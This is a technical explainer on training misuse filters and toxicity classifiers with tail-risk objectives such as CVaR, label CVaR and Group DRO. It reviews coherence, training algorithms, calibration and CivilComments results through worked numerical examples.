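The problem is worse in training, because the objective must also include harmless texts. Otherwise a filter could reach a label CVaR of zero by blocking everything. If harmless texts form one more class and 3% of traffic is harmful, the mass-casualty class is 0.006% of the total, and $\alpha$ would have to be that small for that class to dominate.

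Developers can avoid such tiny values by choosing the shares themselves. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives error bounds for measures of this kind and applies the cap of $1/\alpha$ relative to a reference distribution over subgroups, which need not match the traffic. With equal shares for A's three classes, label CVaR is 0.19 at $\alpha = 1$, which is the macro average from the first example, and reaches 0.5 at $\alpha = 1/3$.

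Once $\alpha$ is small enough, label CVaR is simply the risk of the worst class. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) trains neural networks for that limit directly, looking for the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \sum_c \pi_c\,R_c(\theta),$$

where the maximum is over every possible mix of classes. The paper assumes that the mix may change between training and use but the examples within each class stay alike. Label CVaR depends on the same assumption, so it guards against a change in how often users ask about weapons. It does much less against attackers who rewrite their weapons requests, since those change what the class contains.

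### A separate tail fraction for each class

Xu and colleagues also propose a version with a different cap for each class, which they call label heterogeneous CVaR. The multiplier $q_c$ may now go up to $1/\alpha_c$, and the minimum form becomes

$$\min_t \left\{ t + \sum_c \frac{\pi_c}{\alpha_c}\,(R_c - t)_+ \right\}.$$

Suppose a developer sets $\alpha_c$ to 1 for everyday abuse, 0.5 for serious crime and 0.01 for mass-casualty help. Everyday abuse can then never count for more than its usual 90%, serious crime can at most double, to 19.6%, and mass-casualty help can grow a hundredfold, to 20%. For filter A the worst case uses both of the larger allowances and leaves 60.4% for abuse:

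$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.196 \times 0.05 + 0.604 \times 0.02 \approx 0.122.$$

Filter B has 0.170 and filter C 0.222, so all three come out in the order that most people would probably choose.

This looks like the most useful of the designs for a misuse filter, because the caps are a natural place to put a judgement about severity. However, Xu and colleagues didn't use it that way. To avoid choosing a separate value for every class, they compute the caps from class frequencies:

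$$\alpha_c = b\,\frac{\pi_c^{1/\kappa}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{1/\kappa}},$$

with $b$ between 0 and 1 and a "temperature" $\kappa$ that they normally set to 1. At $\kappa = 1$ this reduces to $\alpha_c = b\,\pi_c$. The largest weight that any class can have is then $\pi_c/\alpha_c = 1/b$, which is at least 1, so the worst class can always take all the weight. With these settings, the measure is exactly the worst class risk, whatever the value of $b$.

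### Forest cover

Xu and colleagues' main real-world test used Covertype, a dataset for predicting which of seven types of forest covers a patch of land. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear model, on 11,340 examples and tested it on 565,892.

| Training objective | Average risk | Worst-class risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.3275 | 0.5111 |
| Equal weight for each class | 0.3765 | 0.5333 |
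| Label CVaR | 0.3384 | 0.5037 |
| Separate α for each class | 0.3979 | 0.4907 |

Compared with average-loss training, both tail measures slightly lowered the worst-class risk but raised the average risk. With a separate $\alpha$ for each class, the worst-class risk fell by 2 percentage points and the average risk rose by 7. The best model still has a risk of nearly one half on its worst class.

Even those 2 points are open to doubt. Xu and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, apparently with $b = 0.05$. By the calculation above, and a similar one for the other two temperatures, all three runs had the same objective, the worst class risk. Their worst-class results were 0.5408, 0.4907 and 0.5050, and the table shows the best of the three. The spread must come from how the optimisation went, and it is larger than the gain over average-loss training.

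The results for label CVaR are similarly uneven. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the worst-class risk was 0.4932, but at $\alpha = 0.01$ it was 0.5474, worse than with ordinary training. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the setting that matches the worst-class figure in the table, Xu and colleagues give an average risk of 0.4060 in one place and 0.3384 in another. If the higher figure is right, label CVaR raised average risk by 8 points and lowered worst-class risk by less than 1 point.

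The method did better on artificial data. Xu and colleagues generated 100,000 training examples with one feature and two classes, and varied the rarer class's share between 2% and 20%. Both versions of label CVaR had a lower worst-class risk than either average-loss training or equal class weights. They also produced similar risks for the two classes, and the choice of $\alpha$ hardly mattered. So the method can work as the theory predicts when there is plenty of data and the model has only one boundary to place. On Covertype, which has seven classes and far less data per feature, the effect is hard to tell from noise.

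### Why the combination should be coherent

Label CVaR is one of many ways to combine class risks into one number. In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) ask which of these ways are reasonable, though for groups of people rather than classes of harm. They want a classifier's average losses on different groups to be similar. They propose splitting the overall risk into one risk per group, then combining these with an aggregator that measures both their mean and how far they deviate from one another. They then set out axioms for the aggregator. According to Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, every aggregator that satisfies these axioms is a coherent risk measure.

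If a risk measure isn't coherent, a developer can sometimes improve a filter's score by making the filter worse. For example, a developer might penalise unequal treatment by adding a multiple of the gap between the worst and best classes to the mean false-negative rate. Suppose there are three classes of equal size, and one filter has false-negative rates of 2%, 5% and 5% while another has 5% in every class. The first filter is better on one class and equal on the others. Its mean is 4% and its gap is 3 points, while the second filter has a mean of 5% and no gap. If the multiple is more than a third, the second filter has the lower total and so the better score.

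The monotonicity axiom rules this out. The mean plus the average excess over the mean, which is a coherent measure, gives 4.67% for the first filter and 5% for the second, the order that monotonicity requires. Williamson and Menon show that CVaR across the groups is another special case, with the practical advantage of keeping the training objective convex when the loss is convex. Label CVaR has the same form, with classes in place of groups.

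The case for coherence is good, but coherence doesn't determine the tail fraction or the severities. If harassment and weapons requests had equal shares, swapping a filter's false-negative rates on them would not change label CVaR.

### Tails inside and across classes

Each class can have its own inner measure, which turns its losses into one class risk, and an outer measure then combines the class risks. Almen and Dentcheva (2025) prove in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* that the combined measure is coherent if the inner and outer measures all are. Monotonicity carries over because if no loss goes up, no class risk can go up, and so the outer measure can't go up either. For subadditivity, when two sets of losses are added together, each class's risk is at most the sum of its two separate risks. Because the outer measure is monotone and subadditive, the same inequality holds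 for the total. Their application is disaster relief, where the classes are areas that compete for supplies.

Applying CVaR both within and across classes doesn't help if decisions are only right or wrong. Suppose the inner measure is CVaR over the worst half of each class. Filter A misses half of the mass-casualty requests and filter B misses three quarters, so the worst half consists entirely of misses for both, and the class risk is 1. With an outer tail of 1%, both filters score 0.28, and the difference between them under label CVaR disappears. An inner tail therefore needs a graded error, such as the distance from the threshold or the cross-entropy.

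Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, apply the stacked design to classifiers. They suggest two outer measures. One is a mixture of the mean and CVaR of the class risks, and the other, which they use in their experiments, is the mean plus an upper semideviation. In its simplest form this is

$$\sum_c \pi_c R_c + \lambda \sum_c \pi_c\,(R_c - \bar R)_+, \qquad \bar R = \sum_c \pi_c R_c,$$

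with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When there are only two classes, the second term is $\lambda\,\pi_1 \pi_2\,|R_1 - R_2|$, a penalty on the gap that is mild enough to keep the measure monotone.

This measure is too mild for rare classes. In its dual form, no class's weight can grow by more than a factor of $1 + \lambda$, so even at $\lambda = 1$ the mass-casualty class's weight can rise only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Filter B still has the lower risk, 0.0257 against 0.0274 for A. The developer has to raise the class's share $\pi_c$ by hand, as Dentcheva and Tian say of classes that need special emphasis.

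Most of their experiments use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and aim at robustness to bad data. In one, they took 1,000 images of each of three digits and mislabeled 10% of the training images. Using a semideviation within each class and a plain average across classes gave a higher average F1 than average-loss training at all four values of $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.95, and small values worked best. When they hid 90% of the pixels instead, a $\lambda$ of 0.05 still did better than average-loss training, but high values did worse.

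The largest effect came with all ten digits, very few images and 90% of the pixels hidden. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the average error on new images fell by 36% to 42% in every class. The tail measure is not a convincing explanation for so large a drop, because at this setting no training example's weight can rise by more than 5%. One possible explanation is the penalty on large parameters that both models have. As Dentcheva and Tian write the two objectives, the ordinary model adds up the losses of the classes and the risk-averse model averages them, so with ten classes the same penalty would be ten times as strong relative to the loss in the risk-averse model. However, they report that $\lambda = 0.01$ made no significant difference in the three-digit test, which counts against this explanation, so the cause remains unclear.

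Only one of the digit experiments compares ways of combining the classes. On the mislabelled three-digit data, the stacked model, which used semideviations both inside and across classes, had an average F1 of 0.7297. The best of four models that used a weighted sum across classes averaged 0.6975, and the stacked model did better in all 30 runs. But the three classes were the same size, and an average F1 doesn't show whether the worst class improved.

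### Three levels

In their 2026 paper, Dentcheva and Tian add a level between examples and classes. They measure risk over the examples in each group, then across the groups in each class, then across the classes. They define the groups by sex, race or both. For a filter, the examples could be single requests, the groups could be chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the classes could be weapons, fraud and harassment.

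They tested the method on two sets of US census records with linear models, 100 runs each, and the same settings throughout. Their main measure of fairness is the lowest recall of any group divided by the highest, so 1 means all groups have equal recall.

| Test, with race as the group | Recall ratio, average loss | Recall ratio, three levels | F1, average loss | F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
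| Income above $50,000 | 0.743 | 0.876 | 0.781 | 0.789 |
| Same, 20% of race labels wrong in training | 0.743 | 0.874 | 0.781 | 0.789 |
| Public health insurance, average of eight states | 0.747 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.669 |

Recall became considerably more even, and F1 rose slightly on the income data. The health insurance test is more demanding because Dentcheva and Tian trained only on data from California. The recall ratio improved in every state, but F1 improved in five states and fell in Texas (by 0.036), Florida and Georgia. An average over the states hides these differences, much as an average over classes hides differences between classes.

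The ratio is not monotone, unlike the objective Dentcheva and Tian train on. It rises when the worst group's recall rises, but also when the best group's recall falls. Since they report the ratio but not the recalls, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from higher recall for the worst group.

The second row of the table is encouraging for filters, because labels for the class of harm are often machine-made and often wrong. Here, wrong group labels in a fifth of the training data made almost no difference. But the smallest racial group was 5% of the income data, or about 700 training examples per run. A class of harm with only 20 real examples could easily contain more misplaced texts than real ones if a fifth of the labels in a filter's training data were wrong.

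### From frequency to severity

In Xu and colleagues' work, classes are the answers that a model chooses among. A misuse filter usually has only two answers, "harmful" and "harmless", and the classes of harm are subdivisions of the first. Applying label CVaR to those two answers would only balance misses against false alarms. The developer instead has to compute a separate risk for each class of harm, which requires a class label for every harmful training example but not for the texts that the filter checks in use.

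Royset points out that risk measures can also even out performance across subgroups when nobody knows who belongs to which, because limiting the largest losses over all individuals limits them in every subgroup. For a filter, this means applying CVaR to the losses on individual texts, which makes no difference with the zero-one loss and has mixed results with surrogate losses, so the class labels are probably worth collecting.

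Nearly all these experiments involve classes that differ in frequency or difficulty, but classes of harm also differ in severity, and the class a filter detects worst may not be the most harmful. In Kang and colleagues' Instagram results, violations of brand rules were among the weakest classes, so label CVaR would shift a filter's training towards trademarks.

Multiplying each class risk by a severity solves that problem, but the severities then largely determine which class has the highest risk. With the original severities of 1, 20 and 10,000, filter A's class risks are 0.02, 1 and 5,000, and its label CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is about 1,001. Filter C's is about 910, so C is ahead again even though it misses most serious crimes. The mass-casualty class has the highest risk for any filter that misses more than 0.2% of it, because the risk for serious crimes can't exceed 20. As long as the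 classes stay in the same order of risk, the worst reweighting doesn't change, and label CVaR is an ordinary average with fixed class weights. At $\alpha = 0.01$, everyday abuse has a weight of zero. Mixing in some of the mean, as in Dentcheva and Tian's other outer measure, would at least give it some weight.

Giving each class its own $\alpha$ handles this better. Setting $\alpha_c = 1$ for trademark violations keeps their weight from rising above its usual share, however many of them the filter misses. The weapons class can have a high cap, and its weight rises above its usual share only while it is among the worst classes. Someone still has to choose the caps, and nobody appears to have tested caps based on severity.

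Model size is another reason for caution. The experiments that found a difference between these designs and average-loss training used linear or kernel models, which can't fit every example and so have to trade performance on one class for performance on another. A large network that memorises its training examples may not face that trade-off. Worst-group training of toxicity models is a closer test for harmful-content classifiers, since it uses text and much larger networks.

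A developer can still use label CVaR to report results, even with these problems. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proposes CVaR across groups as a test of a finished model. Checking every group separately requires a test set that grows with the number of groups, which becomes infeasible when the groups are combinations of several attributes. CVaR across groups gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. Filter A has a pooled false-negative rate of 2.39% and a label CVaR at 1% of 0.14, while filter B has a rate of 2.14% and a label CVaR of 0.19. Reporting both measures would show readers that B has the lower average but does worse on some class.

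## How is a neural network trained to minimise CVaR?

Training a network on CVaR is much like training it on the average loss, except that each step uses only the examples with the highest losses. At a tail fraction of 0.1%, most batches contain no such example, so developers have to sample high-loss examples more often or generate new ones. When the tail fraction is small, the filter with the lowest possible CVaR may also be one that gives every text the same score, which better sampling can't fix.

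### The basic algorithm

With $L$ as the loss on a random training example, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, $t + E[(L-t)_+]/\alpha$, lets a developer minimise CVaR by adjusting the network's parameters and $t$ together. (This $t$ is a level of loss and has nothing to do with the score threshold $\tau$.) One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples at random and compute the loss on each.
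2. Count the losses above $t$. If there are $k$ of them, change $t$ to $t - \eta\,(1 - k/(\alpha n))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. This raises $t$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch lies above it, and lowers $t$ if less does.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example above $t$ and multiply it by $1/\alpha$. All other examples get a gradient of zero.
4. Average these gradients over the batch and move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

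This method has several variants. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) smooths the sharp corner in the loss at $t$. A developer can also avoid using $t$ by sorting each batch by loss and training on the worst fraction $\alpha$. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to predict $t$ from the prompt and $\alpha$. Its language model also takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can change the degree of risk aversion without retraining. The paper's models write answers, but a filter could take $\alpha$ as an input too.

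### Small batches

With $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and batches of 256, the probability that a batch contains at least one tail example is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{256} \approx 0.23.$$

In the other 77% of steps, the network learns nothing and $t$ drifts downwards. When a tail example appears, step 3 multiplies its gradient by 1,000. In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) found that this often caused numerical overflow. They had to use much smaller learning rates, which slowed training.

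Sorting each batch avoids the empty steps but changes the objective. In a batch of 256, a tail of 0.1% is about a quarter of an example, so the method trains on the single worst example. On average, that example ranks at about the worst 0.4% of the data, so the tail is about four times too wide.

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that the CVaR of a random batch is, on average, no higher than the true CVaR. For a batch of $n$ examples and a tail fraction $\alpha$, the gap is at most of the order of $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss, and the variance of the gradient is at most of the order of $1/(\alpha n)$. Both bounds shrink as $\alpha n$, the expected number of tail examples in the batch, grows. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, a batch needs 10,000 examples to include ten from the tail on average.

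In experiments, small batches did much better than these bounds suggest. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, which is similar to training a probe. Nearly all batch sizes above 10 gave only a small bias, and batches of 50 to 5,000 needed 9 to 36 times less computation than using the whole dataset at every step. One of their datasets had 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones. Compared with average-loss training, CVaR and related objectives lowered the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27%, but its accuracy improved only slightly. The typed digits were about 1% of the data, so these results are weak evidence about a tail of 0.1%.

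Small models can still be trained on the whole dataset at every step. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) computes CVaR from the complete sample of losses at each training iteration. This would take far too much computation for a large language model, but the developer of a probe can store the activations once and reuse them. Levy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of gradients any method needs grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$ as the tail fraction $\alpha$ shrinks, even for convex losses.

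### Adaptive sampling

Curi and colleagues change which examples the network sees. They start from the dual form of CVaR, the worst reweighting of the data, and treat training as a game between a sampler, which looks for examples with high losses, and a learner, which tries to lower them:

1. The sampler starts with equal weights for all $N$ training examples.
2. It draws an example according to the current weights, with no example's probability allowed above $1/(\alpha N)$.
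3. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on that example, without the factor of $1/\alpha$.
4. The sampler multiplies the example's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell/q)$, where $\ell$ is its loss, $q$ is the probability with which the sampler drew it, and $\eta$ is a step size. Dividing by $q$ makes up for how rarely some examples come up.

To enforce the cap in step 2, the sampler first draws a set of $\alpha N$ examples, favouring sets with high weights, and then picks one member of the set at random. Training starts by minimising the average loss and gradually shifts towards the examples with the highest losses.

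If the learner can solve weighted training problems well and losses are between 0 and 1, the method's CVaR on the $N$ training examples is guaranteed to come within about $\sqrt{N \ln N / T}$ of the best possible after $T$ draws. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, this guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 9 million draws.

Curi and colleagues compared the method with average-loss training and with the basic algorithm. They used linear models on eight small classification datasets and neural networks on three image datasets. Here are the test results for Adult, a set of census records, and for CIFAR-10:

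| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy | CVaR of cross-entropy | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (linear model) | Average loss | 0.85 | 3.13 | 0.32 |
| | Basic CVaR algorithm | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| | Adaptive sampling | 0.85 | 1.95 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (neural network) | Average loss | 0.94 | 2.49 | 0.24 |
| | Basic CVaR algorithm | 0.59 | 2.02 | 1.32 |
| | Adaptive sampling | 0.94 | 2.36 | 0.25 |

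Adaptive sampling matched the accuracy of average-loss training on both datasets and had a lower CVaR, though only slightly lower on CIFAR-10. In one comparison it also trained faster, reaching 85% training accuracy in 7 passes through the data, compared with 9 for average-loss training. The basic algorithm never got above 70%.

### When the lowest CVaR belongs to a useless filter

Curi and colleagues mainly blame noisy gradients for the basic algorithm's poor accuracy. But on the Adult dataset it had by far the lowest CVaR, the quantity it was supposed to minimise. They note that its predictions were close to uniform. A model that gives every case a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on every case, so its mean loss and CVaR are both 0.69, almost exactly the figures in the table.

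If the tail fraction $\alpha$ is small enough, no classifier has a lower CVaR than one that scores every text 0.5. Let $e$ be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, which is above zero if texts that look alike sometimes have different labels. The examples that have the less likely label for their text, plus an equal number of examples of the same texts with the more likely label, make up a share $2e$ of the data. Putting all the weight on these examples multiplies each one's weight by $1/(2e)$, which CVaR allows when $\alpha \le 2e$. Each text is then equally likely to be harmful or harmless, so no classifier can have a mean cross-entropy below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Every classifier's CVaR is therefore at least 0.69, and scoring everything 0.5 achieves that.

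A model trained on average loss misclassifies 15% of the Adult dataset, and these tests used a 1% tail, so the condition almost certainly holds there. Adaptive sampling gave a more useful model partly because it did not fully minimise CVaR. Curi and colleagues also chose its settings by validation accuracy.

A tail of 0.1% is too small for a filter trained with CVaR over all texts, including harmless ones, if even 0.05% of its decisions are unavoidably wrong. Ambiguous requests alone could easily cause more errors than that. A large network may avoid this problem during training by memorising the ambiguous examples, but that teaches it nothing useful about new ones.

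### Generated tail examples

Adaptive sampling can only choose among examples the developer already has. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Informative Samples for Risk-Averse Fine-Tuning of Downstream Tasks*, generate new ones. They start with a model trained on the average loss and use its losses to steer a diffusion model towards generating inputs that the first model handles badly. In the simplest version, if two inputs are equally common naturally, one with a loss of 4.6 is generated 460 times as often as one with a loss of 0.01.

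They then use CVaR to fine-tune the model on the generated inputs. To avoid exaggerating how common the hard inputs are, they weight each one in inverse proportion to its original loss. The objective is therefore still the CVaR of the natural data, but far more of the batch contributes to it.

They tested this on a toy regression problem with three clusters of points, the rarest making up 0.1% of the data, and on compressing measurements of wireless channels. All methods had the same number of samples. These are the CVaRs, with lower figures better:

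| Task and tail fraction | Average loss | CVaR, ordinary samples | CVaR, generated tail samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy regression, 1% | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.072 |
| Toy regression, 50% | 0.0130 | 0.0078 | 0.0050 |
| Wireless compression, 1% (thousandths) | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.10 |
| Wireless compression, 50% (thousandths) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

At a tail of 1%, CVaR training on ordinary samples was barely better than average-loss training on either task. Generated samples reduced CVaR by about 80% on the toy problem and by 5% on the realistic one, though the other methods' results on the toy problem varied enormously between runs. So the main obstacle in these tests was a shortage of tail examples rather than the choice of objective.

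Doing this for a filter would be harder. Kim and colleagues steer the generator with gradients, which doesn't carry over directly to text. A developer could instead have a language model write many requests and keep those that the filter scores badly. Someone would then have to decide whether each request is really harmful, whereas in both of Kim and colleagues' tasks the correct answer comes with the input. The generator must also be able to produce the rare kind of input, and it probably won't invent a way of disguising a weapons request that it has never seen.

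### Practical choices

Most working methods begin with average-loss training. An untrained filter scores every text near 0.5, so the texts with the worst 1% of losses are close to a random selection. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to continue a text without toxicity, starting from a model already fine-tuned on acceptable text. It uses whole batches at first, then steadily reduces the share of each batch used for training to the target $\alpha$.

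They took this schedule from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where it solves a problem called "blindness to success". In one test, an agent had to cross a maze. After about ten iterations, the worst 5% of attempts in most batches were all ones where the agent had stayed away from the target. These attempts had identical scores, so the agent could learn nothing from them. A filter is less prone to this problem because each training text comes with the right answer, while an agent has to discover good behaviour by trying it. But lowering $\alpha$ gradually takes little extra work, and it lets the filter learn general features of harmful text before it concentrates on the exceptions.

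Another option is to keep some of the mean in the objective permanently. *Risk-Aware Learning for Scalable Voltage Optimization in Distribution Grids* (2021) does this because minimising CVaR alone can raise the average loss considerably. If CVaR has a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ and the mean has a weight of 0.9, then at $\alpha = 1\%$ an example outside the tail has a weight of 0.9 and one inside has a weight of 10.9, so every batch contributes to the gradient. The mixture also helps prevent the useless filter, but only if $\lambda$ is small. With the Adult figures above, the average-loss model beats a constant score of 0.5 only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.13.

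Sampling by class ensures that rare harms appear in every batch. If 20 of 10,000 harmful training texts concern mass-casualty weapons, a random batch of 256 harmful texts has only a 40% chance of containing any of them. A developer can reserve 16 places in each batch for every class, compute each class risk from those 16 texts, and apply label CVaR to the results. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) also adjusts the sampling probabilities of the classes during training, much as Curi and colleagues do for single examples. Adjusting them by class is easier, because a filter with 14 classes needs only 14 weights. The drawback is that texts from rare classes are repeated often. With 16 places for 20 texts, each text appears in 80% of the batches, and the network will soon memorise it.

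Class sampling and CVaR can also work together. Curi and colleagues removed examples of one class until it made up only 10% of the training data, then tested on the original mix. On Spambase, a set of spam and ordinary emails, average-loss training was 69% accurate and adaptive sampling 77%. Repeating examples of the rare class until the classes were balanced raised these figures to 74% and 88%. Adaptive sampling with balancing was the most accurate of the rebalanced methods on six of the eight datasets, but the least accurate on Adult.

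Developers also have to decide when to stop training. In *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* (2020), training on the worst part of each batch became worse than average-loss training after about 40 passes through the data, apparently because of over-training. In *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, Holland and Haress (2020) train several candidates and choose the one with the lowest estimated CVaR on separate data. They use half of that data to find where the tail begins and the other half to average the losses in the tail. Developers choosing a filter this way need a second check, such as recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because CVaR alone could select a candidate that scores everything 0.5.

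### Calibration and the threshold

A filter is calibrated if its scores are accurate probabilities, so that 30% of the texts it scores at 0.3 are harmful. Training to minimise average cross-entropy loss encourages this. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that the average of such a loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, which measures how poorly the scores separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

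Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, extend this to CVaR. With $\alpha$ as the share of cases in the tail, their result rests on the identity

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{mean} + (1-\alpha)\big(\text{mean in the tail} - \text{mean outside it}\big).$$

Each of the three means splits into calibration and refinement. Verma and colleagues conclude that minimising CVaR improves both in the tail at the expense of the rest. CVaR does not depend on calibration outside the tail. The term with the minus sign would, on its own, reward bad calibration there, but losses outside the tail also count in the first term, with a weight of $1-\alpha$, so the two contributions cancel. Calibration outside the tail gets worse only where that helps to reduce the losses inside.

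If a filter can't tell a group of texts apart and 2% of them are harmful, training on average loss gives them all a calibrated score of 0.02. When the filter is trained on the same group with CVaR at 10%, the tail contains the harmful 2% and another 8% that are harmless. A fifth of the tail is therefore harmful, and the score that minimises CVaR is 0.2.

If the texts vary in how likely they are to be harmful, and the filter is flexible enough, the best score for a text with probability $p$ is

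$$\min\{\max\{p, f\},\, 1-f\}, \qquad f = 1 - e^{-t}.$$

Scores below a floor $f$ move up to $f$, and scores above $1-f$ move down to $1-f$. A harmless text that scores below $f$ is already outside the tail, so lowering its score would not reduce CVaR, but it would increase the loss if the text turned out to be harmful. The floor rises as $\alpha$ shrinks, until every score is 0.5.

This matters when a developer compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the developer considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and therefore blocks anything above 0.1. The calibrated filter lets the group through. The CVaR filter scores it 0.2 and blocks it, causing 49 false alarms for each harmful text caught, when the developer would accept at most nine.

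A developer can partly correct this by recalibrating, which means using new data to estimate how often texts with each score are harmful. Many developers avoid the issue by choosing the threshold from a target false-positive rate, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Neither approach can restore distinctions that training has removed. With a floor of 0.2, texts with an 85% and a 99.9% chance of being harmful both score 0.8, yet a filter that may flag only 0.1% of harmless traffic has to tell such texts apart. Real networks won't produce exact ties, but they could rank confident cases less reliably.

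The one experiment by Verma and colleagues is more encouraging. They fitted a logistic regression to 5,000 simulated patients, 20% of whom had a disease. Compared with average-loss training, CVaR training reduced the calibration error from 6.44% to 3.67% overall and from 21.08% to 7.53% among patients with the disease. However, by the paper's definition, the tail was the worst 70% of cases, far more than a developer would use for rare harms. The improvement among patients with the disease may also mostly mean that their scores went up, since everyone in that group is a positive case.

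## Has tail-averse training improved toxicity classifiers?

Tail-averse training has helped toxicity classifiers somewhat, but the experiments don't measure severe misses. Most of them use CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. In three of the four published comparisons on this dataset, CVaR training changed accuracy on the worst group of comments by between −0.7 and +5.5 percentage points. The fourth, which used a weak linear classifier, found a much larger gain. Training directly on the worst group has improved accuracy more, but balancing toxic and harmless comments works about as well as that. The groups depend on which identities a comment mentions, not on how much damage a miss could do.

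### Worst-group accuracy

*WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for models used on different data than they were trained on, includes a version of CivilComments with 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. The training set has 269,038 comments and the test set has 133,782, drawn from different articles.

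Eight identities and two labels make 16 overlapping groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of the 16. Accuracy equals recall for a group of toxic comments, and one minus the false-positive rate for a group of harmless ones. A worst-group accuracy of 60% could therefore mean that a classifier misses 40% of the toxic comments that mention Christians, or that it flags 40% of the harmless comments that mention Black people.

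A toxicity classifier's worst errors can be missed toxic comments or false alarms on harmless ones. With average-loss training, the *WILDS* classifier missed 42.6% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. The classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) had its lowest CivilComments accuracy, 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black identity, so it wrongly flagged 56% of them. Improving the worst group would mainly reduce misses in the first classifier and false alarms in the second.

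### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' method of training on the worst group's average loss goes by the name Group DRO. It gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses after each batch, and trains the network on the weighted sum. *WILDS* reports these results for DistilBERT, a small language model, averaged over five runs:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
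|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and harmless comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO with those two groups | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal sampling of four groups (label, and whether the comment mentions Black identity) | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO with those four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by up to 14 points but added about 3,000 wrong decisions on the test set. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points without identifying the worst group, and the difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between runs. A version of Group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, did about as well as the others.

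The gain did include fewer misses. With two-group Group DRO, the classifier missed 28.0% of the toxic comments about other religions, down from 42.6%. Its errors still varied a lot by identity. It missed 30.8% of toxic comments that mention Christians and flagged 7.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 20.4% and 27.8% for comments that mention Black identity. The classifier still seems to treat mentions of some identities as a sign of toxicity.

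### CVaR over single comments

Unlike group DRO, CVaR doesn't need group labels for the training comments. A low CVaR still guarantees a low average loss in every group, as long as the tail fraction is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, both tested CVaR on CivilComments. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, included it in a comparison of 20 methods, using a smaller version of the dataset. The most recent comparison comes from Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, who trained a linear classifier on the words in each comment. Each cell below gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

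| Source | Average loss | CVaR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 88.9 / 69.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 85.4 / 63.2 | 83.5 / 68.7 | 83.1 / 69.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 89.1 / 2.2 | 83.5 / 23.0 | 77.0 / 45.6 |

The linear classifier gained 21 points from CVaR, by far the most of any model. With average-loss training, it probably labeled nearly every comment harmless, which gives high average accuracy but almost no recall. The effect on the other models is small, and the 95% interval around Zhai and colleagues' CVaR figure extends 4.4 points either way.

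These experiments provide little evidence about very small tails. Zhai and colleagues got their best result with a tail of 10%, and Chen and colleagues with 5%. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 1,003 training examples, or 0.37% of the data. The guarantee would cover every group only if the tail were no larger than 0.37%.

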